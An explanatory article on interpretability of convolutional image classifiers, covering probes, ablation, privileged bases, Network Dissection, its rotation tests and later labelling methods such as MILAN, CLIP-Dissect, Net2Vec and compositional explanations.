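# Concept activation vectors, Network Dissection and circuits in convolutional vision networks

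## How a convolutional network represents an image

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises what an image shows by passing its pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums over small regions of the previous layer. Such networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many passes through a set of labelled photographs until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The trained network may distinguish a husky from an Eskimo dog even though nobody knows what any one of its intermediate values represents.

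Between 2017 and 2021, interpretability researchers developed four methods for studying how networks represent images. Network Dissection labels a single channel of a layer with a word. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, starts from a concept that a person supplies and tests for it across a whole layer. Feature visualization generates an image that strongly excites a chosen part of the network, and the circuits work traces a computation through the weights. All four start from the numbers a network computes from an image, so it helps to follow one image through the network.

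### From pixels to class scores

Take a colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high. The network receives it as a block of 32×32×3 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value at each position. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights, 5×5×3 in the example that Li and colleagues use. The layer lays the filter over one 5×5 patch, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the pixel value under it, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. Out comes a single number, which tends to be high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Then the filter moves along by one pixel and the layer repeats the sum. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into a row of 32 at 28 places, so the whole sweep gives a 28×28 grid of numbers, the activation map. (Designers often pad the border with zeros so that the map keeps the size of the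 input.)

A layer with six filters produces six maps. A unit is one channel of the layer, or one filter together with the map it produces. Many papers call a unit a "neuron" or "filter". Because a filter applies the same weights at every position, an edge in the top left corner produces the same response as an identical edge in the bottom right, and if the photograph shifts, the map shifts with it.

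The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a step like this, two convolutions in a row would amount to one larger convolution, and depth would add nothing. Many networks then shrink the maps by pooling. Max pooling with a 2×2 window keeps only the largest number in each block of four, so a map with the rows (1, 1, 2, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (3, 2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes one with the rows (6, 8) and (3, 4). Pooling has no weights to learn. It discards some information about exact position and lets later filters cover more of the photograph.

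The second convolutional layer takes the stack of six maps as its input, just as the first layer took the three colours. Its filters are 5×5×6 and span the full stack, so each new unit is a weighted combination of all six earlier units over a small area. Ten of these filters, applied directly to the 28×28×6 block, produce a 24×24×10 block. Each value in this block depends on a 9×9 region of the original image, compared with 5×5 for the first layer, and the region keeps growing with depth. First-layer filters often respond to edges at a particular angle or to pairs of opposing colours, while deeper ones often respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. At the end, one or more fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turn the last maps into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to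 one.

### Units and directions

There are two ways to slice a 28×28×6 block. Slicing it by unit gives six activation maps, each showing where in the image a unit is active. Slicing it by position gives a 28×28 grid with a list of six numbers at every point. Each list is a vector, or a point in a six-dimensional space. Both ways keep all the information, but treating the activations as vectors allows for patterns that don't belong to any single unit.

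An invented layer of just two units is enough to show this. Suppose that four image patches produce the following activations:

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Striped, dim | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain, bright | 4 | 5 | −1 | 9 |
| Plain, dim | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

No threshold on unit 1 alone separates striped patches from plain ones, because the striped patches give 5 and 2 and the plain ones 4 and 1. No threshold on unit 2 works either. But subtracting unit 2's activation from unit 1's gives 1 for every striped patch and −1 for every plain one. The weights of that subtraction, (1, −1), are a direction in the layer's activation space. The weights of the sum, (1, 1), are another direction, which tracks brightness.

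A unit is also a direction, one that lies along a coordinate axis. In a layer with two units, unit 1 is the direction (1, 0). A layer of 256 units has 256 axes and infinitely many other directions. It may also store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, a hypothesis called superposition. Network Dissection in its basic form examines the axes, while TCAV fits a direction to examples. Whether it is better to look for concepts along the axes or in other directions depends on whether training tends to align concepts with units, which is an empirical question.

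### The networks and their training images

Four architectures recur in this research. One is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has five convolutional layers and about 60 million weights. Its designers counted hundreds of thousands of neurons because they counted every position of every map separately. If each map is counted as one unit, the convolutional layers have 1,376 units.

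*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a deeper network of the same plain kind. Its best versions have 16 to 19 layers of weights, and all its convolutional filters are 3×3. Three such layers in a row cover the same region as one layer of 7×7 filters, but they use about half the weights and apply three ReLUs instead of one.

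InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, has 22 layers and about one-twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, according to *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). Most of the network consists of modules, labelled 3a to 5b. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step in parallel on the same input, then stacks the resulting maps. Module 4a, for instance, outputs 512 units: 192 from the 1×1 branch, 208 from the 3×3, 48 from the 5×5 and 64 from pooling. The circuits researchers chose this network, and in their introduction in the online journal Distill they estimated that it has around 10,000 units, which they thought was few enough for a group to study one by one.

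ResNet has up to 152 layers. Before it, simply stacking more layers had stopped improving accuracy. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than a plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). They solved this with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the layers inside the block only have to compute a correction. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

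The training images matter as much as the architecture. ImageNet, in the version that most of this work uses, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. Places is a collection of scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used two subsets of it, Places205 with 2.4 million images in 205 classes and Places365 with 1.6 million in 365. A scene label names the kind of place and not the things in it, so if a unit in a Places network responds to lamps, it developed that response without lamp labels.

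### Detecting a property and using it

Researchers can find a direction such as (1, −1) by eye when a layer has two units, but this is impractical with 512. They usually use a linear probe instead, which is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input. The probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations and each row of *W* is a direction. Training adjusts only *W* and *b* and leaves the network fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network, which take readings without changing anything.

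In a 50-layer ResNet, linear probes for the ImageNet classes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. The error fell at almost every step in between. Later layers can't contain more information about the image than the pixels do, because they are computed from those pixels. The layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

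Even a probe used only for measurement can memorise its training examples if it has too many inputs, and an early layer may have millions of values when each position is counted separately. Alain and Bengio therefore averaged over positions or used a fixed random subset of the values, and they preferred to measure error on images the probe had not trained on.

A more serious limit is that a probe can accurately read information that the network does not use. Alain and Bengio also trained probes on a small network for handwritten digits while the network's weights were still random. The probe's error fell from 8% to 2% through these random layers, which they reasonably took as a sign that random transformations can help classification. But the untrained network was not using the identity of the digits for anything. A probe could still identify them from its activations with 98% accuracy because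 the probe itself had been trained on the labels.

A trained network can likewise contain information that doesn't affect its output. Suppose the next layer in the two-unit example computes a class score by adding unit 1 and unit 2. The score is 9 for both bright patches and 3 for both dim ones, whether or not they have stripes. A probe would detect stripes perfectly, even though stripes would have no effect on the output.

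To learn whether the network uses something, a researcher has to intervene. In ablation, the researcher sets a unit or a direction to zero, or to another fixed value, and observes how the output changes. For the bright striped patch, removing the stripe direction means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along (1, −1). This changes the activations from (5, 4) to (4.5, 4.5) and leaves the score at 9. Setting unit 1 to zero instead lowers the score from 9 to 4.

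Ablation has pitfalls too. Unit 1 is never zero on any of the four patches, so part of the drop may come from putting the network into a state that never occurs in practice. Replacing unit 1 with its average over the patches, 3, gives a score of 7, a much smaller effect. A weak effect can also mislead, because a second unit may carry the same information and compensate. Still, ablation tests whether the network uses a unit, which a probe alone does not.

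### Residual streams and privileged bases

Researchers later applied probes and directions to transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Every layer reads that vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. In its course notes, the Bau Lab credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea.

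A transformer's residual stream uses the same kind of skip connection as ResNet, but with a difference that matters a good deal for interpreting single units. In the original ResNet, described by He and colleagues, a block takes its input **x**, computes **y** = F(**x**) + **x**, and then applies a ReLU to **y**, so the running total passes through a ReLU after every addition. The transformer's residual stream has no such unit-by-unit nonlinearity.

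The choice of axes matters because a ReLU's output depends on it. A ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A purely linear step does not depend on the axes, because one can rotate a layer's activations, build the reverse rotation into the next set of weights, and get exactly the same output. When the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes, as a ReLU does, the axes form a privileged basis. All the convolutions in InceptionV1 have a ReLU, so its units form a privileged basis. The basis can remain privileged even if the ReLU is moved. In the revised ResNet of *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), the skip path is purely additive, but each block still starts by applying a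 ReLU to its input from that path.

In a transformer, the layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so in principle one could rotate the whole stream without changing what the model computes. A single coordinate should then mean nothing in particular. In practice, large transformers have a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The outliers remained when they replaced the normalisation step, the one notable operation in the forward pass that depends on the axes, with a version that does not. They also trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as ordinary ones. They provisionally attribute the outliers to the training algorithm, Adam, which scales the update of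 each weight separately. The residual stream therefore does have somewhat special axes, but they are apparently a by-product of training and not necessary for the model to perform well.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee it. Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet to test whether features align with units in convolutional networks.

Network Dissection was the first of the four methods, appearing in spring 2017. In November 2017, Distill published the version of feature visualization that later work built on, and the TCAV preprint followed at the end of the month. The circuits articles on InceptionV1 ran from March 2020 into 2021.

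## Network Dissection: naming the units of a trained network

Before 2017, to learn what a unit responds to, researchers collected the photographs that activated it most and asked people what the photographs had in common. This works for a small network but takes too long for one the size of ResNet. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the task in *Network Dissection* (2017), using photographs in which people had already marked what the pixels show. Their method compares the places where a unit is active with the places where, say, a lamp appears, and labels the unit "lamp" if the two overlap enough.

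### The procedure

The photographs come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Its labels fall into six categories:

| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

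These counts add up to 1,376, but the paper gives a total of 1,197 concepts, perhaps because a word that occurs in two categories counts only once. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and the others apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

The researchers run every Broden image through the trained network, leave the weights alone, and record the activation map of each unit. For unit *k* they then find the threshold *T*ₖ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. An activation map is much coarser than the photograph, so they enlarge it to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the missing values with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ form the unit's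 mask, *M*ₖ(*x*), for image *x*. If *L*꜀(*x*) is the set of pixels with the label *c*, the score is the intersection over union:

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

Both sums run over all the images that have at least one label from the same category as *c*, so each pair of a unit and a concept gets a single score for the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if that score is above 0.04. A unit that passes for several concepts keeps only the label with the highest score. The researchers summarise a layer by counting the different concepts that label at least one unit, which they call unique detectors, so ten lamp units add only one to the count.

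Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 4,000, and the two overlap on 300. The union is then 4,700 pixels and the IoU is 300/4,700, or about 0.064. This is high enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector, although 70% of its mask lies outside the lamps and it misses 92.5% of the lamp pixels. With these mask and lamp sizes, the minimum overlap needed is 193 pixels.

This is a loose standard for saying that a unit "detects lamps", but it is well above chance. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, the total is 200,000, and lamps make up 2% of it. A mask of the same size placed at random would overlap with lamps on about 20 pixels, for an IoU of 0.004. The activation threshold also limits the maximum score. A mask entirely on lamps would have an IoU of only 0.25, because it is a quarter of the size of the lamp area. The best train detector in a ResNet-152 scored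 0.293, and the best house detector in a VGG-16 scored 0.070.

A unit with a low IoU can still be quite a good indicator that an object is somewhere in the picture. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses an updated version of the method, with a top 1% threshold and masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically. One VGG-16 unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a cut-off on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

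The activation threshold affects the labels more than the IoU cut-off does. Changing the cut-off of 0.04 changes how many units count as detectors, but according to Bau and colleagues the ranking of networks stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the activation threshold, however, many units switched from specific labels to general ones such as colours and textures. For example, one AlexNet unit best matched paintings at 0.5% and another best matched horses, but at looser thresholds both best matched the colour brown. A Network Dissection label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, and the unit's moderate responses may follow something else.

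### How people judged the labels

To check the labels, the researchers hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. Some descriptions came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study, and the raters did not know the source of each. The units came from all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205.

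| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method did worst at conv1, where units respond to simple colours and patterns. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden having too few colour and texture labels to describe most of these units well. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units, compared with 90% of the human labels. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the method's labels, compared with 96% of the human labels. Some disagreements are matters of interpretation. For example, people described one conv4 unit as responding to windows, while the closest label in Broden was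 the texture "chequered".

The percentages exclude units that people could not describe, which were 62 of the 256 at conv5. They are also based only on each unit's strongest responses, so a label that fits the top 15 images but few others would have passed.

### Are units special?

In the earlier paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most excite a single unit with the images that score highest along a random direction. The images in each set seemed to share a recognisable property, so they concluded that individual units are no more meaningful than random directions. If they were right, a label such as "lamp" would tell us nothing special about a unit, because almost any direction would get a label too. But they relied on looking at example images from a digit classifier and AlexNet, and did not count how often units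 or random directions matched a concept.

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to count the unique detectors among the 256 units of conv5, in an AlexNet trained on Places205, before and after a random rotation. To make the rotation, they drew a 256×256 matrix of random numbers and used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to turn it into an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's activation vector at some position, then *Qf*(*x*) is a new list of 256 numbers, each a different mixture of all the original units. They treated each mixture as a unit, recomputed the thresholds and masks, and counted the unique detectors again.

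The rotation cut the number of unique detectors by 80%. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, it would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. The researchers also turned the axes gradually from their original position towards *Q*, and the count fell further as they turned. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on Places365 and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, and it dropped more in the Places network, which had more to begin with.

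The rotation doesn't reduce the network's accuracy because the next set of weights can include the reverse rotation, the transpose *Q*ᵀ. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations without being given *Q*ᵀ. They froze the lower layers of AlexNet, reset the upper ones and retrained them on Places365. Accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one has far fewer units that match a concept.

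The result is strong evidence that training aligns some concepts with units, as one might expect when ReLUs give the network a privileged basis. The test could have come out the other way, because a rotation can also align a concept with a unit. In the invented two-unit layer of the previous section, where stripes lay along (1, −1), a 45-degree rotation would have created a stripe unit.

However, the test compares units only with random directions. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/16), so it would rarely come close to the best direction for lamps, even if that direction lay far from every unit. The test therefore does not show whether a direction fitted to examples of lamps would match them better than the best unit does. The 80% figure is the drop in the number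 of concepts above the cut-off, not the share of concepts that belong to single units. A concept spread across twenty units may be missing from the count both before and after rotation.

Zhou and colleagues also found a case in which the top images made a direction look more selective than it was, which may explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The best head detector among the rotated axes had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

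### What changes the number of detectors

The researchers compared networks by the number of unique detectors in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places had more than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects and recognising them helps to identify the scene.

Bau and colleagues suggested that greater depth allows more interpretable units, but wider layers also have more units that could match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the count may favour large networks, and when they divided it by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranked first. The ranking by raw count therefore doesn't show that a typical ResNet unit is easier to label than a typical VGG unit.

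The training task strongly affected which detectors emerged, even when the architecture was much the same. The researchers tested several versions of AlexNet trained without human labels on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, or adding colour to a grey image. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to produce captions, and many object detectors emerged. This fits their view that units come to represent whatever the task requires, since captions name objects.

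Retraining AlexNet from different random starting weights produced similar numbers of detectors each time. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations over a batch of training images, reduced the number considerably, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, but they did not test this. Batch normalisation cannot fully explain the number of detectors, because ResNet-152 uses it throughout and still had the most.

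They also tripled the width of conv5 from 256 to 768 units and replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with a simple average. Accuracy on Places365 fell by about half a percentage point, while the number of unique detectors rose substantially. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. They suggested that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it classify scenes. Broden may also limit the count, because a unit that detects something Broden has no label for is not counted.

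A unit's label can also change with further training. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places365. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. One unit that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector. For most of the 117, the old and new concepts were visually similar: 47 in shape, 31 in texture and 18 in colour. A unit's label may therefore be the closest available word for a visual pattern that several kinds of object share.

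Some units responded to more than one kind of thing. In a GoogLeNet trained on Places365, unit 225 of module 4e was one of the two best dog detectors, with an IoU of 0.152, but it was also active on horses. Unit 759 was one of the two best airplane detectors, with an IoU of 0.144, and it responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Bau and colleagues described these units as responding to generalisations of concepts. That seems fair for dogs and horses, which look alike in many ways, and perhaps for a smooth white fuselage and an ellipsoid. But the method keeps only the highest-scoring label, so its summary records these units only as "dog" and "airplane". Later researchers found units whose triggers had no obvious connection and called them polysemantic neurons.

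### Beyond a fixed list of labels

Network Dissection can only give a unit a label that is in Broden. Zhou and colleagues gave the corner of a room as an example of a concept missing from Broden. A unit may also be too specific for the available labels. If it responds only to the legs of wooden stools, it covers a small part of the area labelled "chair", and its overlap with that label may fall below the cut-off. Adding a concept takes a lot of work because people have to outline it in many photographs. The 2020 update used a segmentation model to raise the number of concepts to 1,825 without new outlines for each test image, but people still had to outline the images used to train that model.

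One way round this is to generate a description instead of choosing from a list. MILAN, a method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), learned to do this from people. Its developers collected the 15 strongest images for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, highlighted the active regions, and asked three people per unit to write down what the regions had in common. They trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit with image set *E*, MILAN looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

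log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

The first term is high when people would be likely to describe these images with *d*. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any unit, so vague descriptions are chosen less often. λ is set to 0.2.

MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's labels were. On four networks not used to train MILAN, its descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, while Network Dissection's labels scored 0.21 to 0.25. Part of this advantage may come from style, because MILAN learned to write phrases like those of the human annotators, while Network Dissection gives a single label. MILAN also made mistakes that a method with a fixed list of labels would not. It described one unit as responding to "noodle dishes", where people had described yellow and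 green animals, food, instruments and objects. For another unit, which responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes. MILAN's developers called the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022) avoided collecting descriptions by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text to give a picture and a matching phrase similar vectors. The user of their method, CLIP-Dissect, supplies a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, and CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. For each image, the method averages a unit's activation map to get one number. It labels the unit with the word whose scores best follow those numbers across the images, giving most weight to images that activate the unit strongly. CLIP-Dissect labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

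Oikarinen and Weng compared the methods objectively on a network's final layer, where each unit stands for a class and the correct label is the class name. On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of these units exactly right and Network Dissection 43.82%, when both used Broden's images and labels. Final-layer units are an easy case, though, because training ties each to a named category. Human evaluators judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units to be a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

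CLIP-Dissect makes the list of labels easy to extend, but it still needs a list, as *LINE* (2026) points out in a comparison of labelling methods. The choice of list matters a good deal. For the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the true class names was 0.53 with a list of 20,000 common English words. It rose to 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names, but units in a hidden layer have no known correct names from which to make such a list.

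An open vocabulary can also make labels harder to trust. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to a ResNet-50, repeating the labelling on 100 random resamples of the data. CLIP-Dissect captured some concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as birding, but it also tended to choose abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Such labels are hard to check against the pixels of an image.

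### Testing the labels

As free-form labels spread, researchers needed a way to tell which ones to believe. The usual check was still the one from 2017, in which people see a unit's top images and decide whether a label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explained in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* why this isn't enough. They imagined a unit that responds only to pets and tested it on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Raters who saw only the three images that excite the unit would give "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score, because both labels fit all three. The IoU of "pet" is 1, but that of "animal" is only 3/6, or 0.5, because "animal" also covers the three images to which the unit does not respond.

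The paper generalizes this into two tests. One removes half of the correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds extra labels, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU. Network Dissection's score therefore did better than the human check meant to validate it. The paper treats passing as a minimum requirement, and a label with an IoU above 0.04 can still be a poor description.

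A related problem is that a unit's top images may share features that have nothing to do with its response. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives a medical example. Several methods labelled a unit "trichoscopic close-up" because its top images looked like trichoscopy, a technique for taking magnified photographs of hair and scalp. But the contrasting images, chosen to be similar without exciting the unit in the same way, also came from trichoscopy, so the label could not explain the unit's response. Showing the labelling method both sets of images is meant to rule out such labels.

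In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a human study to measure how well the presence of a concept correlates with a unit's activation across all the images in a dataset, not just the images that activate it most. Asking people about every image would have cost about $108,000. They reduced this to $720 by selecting the most informative images and correcting statistically for the selection and for raters' mistakes. They compared the most popular labelling methods on two vision networks, and Linear Explanations did best, ahead of newer methods based on large language models. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat.

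## Whether a single unit carries a concept on its own

Network Dissection left open whether a combination of units would match a concept better than the best single unit, and whether the network relies on the labeled units. In 2018, several groups studied these questions by fitting combinations of units to concepts and by switching units off.

### One unit or many

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that a network must represent at least some concepts with several units together, because a layer has only a few hundred units and interpreting complex scenes probably takes many more concepts than that. To find out how common this is, they compared the best single unit for each concept with a learned combination of all the units in the layer. Most of their tests used Broden's labelled images and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

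Their first task was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that show a concept. The single-unit version takes each unit's mask from its top 0.5% of activations, much as Network Dissection does. The researchers chose the unit whose mask had the highest IoU with the concept on training images, then measured its IoU on separate validation images. The combination uses the same masks but gives each one a learned weight:

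*M*(*x*) = σ(Σ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ])

Here *A*ₖ(*x*) is the activation map of unit *k*, 1[…] equals 1 where the unit is above its threshold *T*ₖ and 0 elsewhere, and the function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the predicted mask if this value is above one half, which means the weights of the active units add up to more than zero. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur unit, 1 for a snout unit and −4 for a grass unit. A pixel where only the fur and snout units are active has a sum of 3, so it is included in the mask. If the grass unit is also active, the sum is −1 and the pixel is excluded.

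The second task, classification, involves only deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The researchers averaged each activation map to a single number, without a threshold, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. To find how many units are needed to classify a concept, they kept only the units with the largest weights, trained a new classifier on those alone, and repeated this for groups of different sizes.

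On average, combinations of units did better than the best single unit on both segmentation and classification, from the first layer on. For some colours they did up to four times as well. In conv5 they equalled or beat the best unit for 75.7% of concepts on segmentation and 88.1% on classification. A single unit is a combination with all the other weights at zero, so with ideal training a combination should never do worse. Fong and Vedaldi traced the exceptions mostly to concepts with very few training images, for which the weights overfitted, and to objects that cover less than 1% of an image.

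Segmentation performance in conv5 levelled off at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128, half the layer, for colours. Classification needed about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. Later papers, such as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), used the 16-unit version as a baseline.

The activation threshold probably exaggerates the gap on segmentation. It limits the IoU of a single unit, to about 0.05 for a colour that fills 10% of the pixels, while a combination can join many small masks into a large one. The limit is strictest for concepts that cover large areas, as colours do, and it may explain part of the fourfold advantage and the need for 128 units. But combinations also did better on classification, which has no such threshold.

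Net2Vec's learned weights are a kind of linear probe, which may pick up information that the network doesn't use. Net2Vec shows that the best unit for a concept usually lacks information about it that other units in the layer contain. For about 82% of the segmentation concepts in conv5, a unit's own IoU correlated significantly with its weight in the combination (counting negative weights as zero), so the units that Network Dissection would pick still tend to contribute a lot.

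Each concept's weights form a vector with one number per unit, and Fong and Vedaldi compared these vectors. The closest to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. Adding the vectors for "grass" and "blue" and subtracting "green" gave a vector closest to "sky", but the match was weak, with a cosine similarity of 0.17.

### Units that several concepts share

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts had the same best unit. In conv1, about 15% of the units were the best choice for at least 20 concepts on segmentation and at least 30 on classification. In most layers, a substantial share of the units were never the best choice for any concept. Some of this sharing in conv1 was unavoidable, because the researchers tested 682 concepts on segmentation, or 10.7 per conv1 unit. Some units therefore had to be the best available for many concepts, even if they matched none of them well.

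Unit 66 of conv5 is a more informative case. It matched sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a grazing animal.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Even if concepts usually involve several units, a single unit can seem to carry one on its own. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this is because researchers had mostly looked at the strongest activations, which favour easy cases. On many images containing a dog, the best dog unit never reached its threshold, so its IoU for those images was zero. A score summed over the whole dataset doesn't show how often this happens, and a gallery of top images leaves these images out.

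They proposed showing examples from across the IoU range instead. For dogs and airplanes, they sorted the images with a non-zero IoU and took one from each tenth of the range. The combination's masks were informative for most of these images, even those with low IoU. The single unit's masks made sense only in the higher tenths, even though the comparison excluded the images it had missed completely.

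Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a unit's highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that activate the unit more weakly are often very different from the images that activate it most strongly, and can't be reliably predicted from them.

### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

A unit that responds to several things may still follow a single rule that one word can't express. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore allowed labels to be logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with single Broden concepts, as in Network Dissection. It keeps the ten with the highest IoU, extends each with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and repeats both steps until the formulas reach a maximum length.

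"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with logical formulas that combine several concepts. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean intersection over union (IoU) was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a 68% increase. For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, and excludes football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

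Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return a shorter one. The content of the formulas is better evidence of what the units do. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to a visual pattern that Broden has no label for. One of these had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three things that share vertical rails. The remaining 10 were narrower versions of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue.

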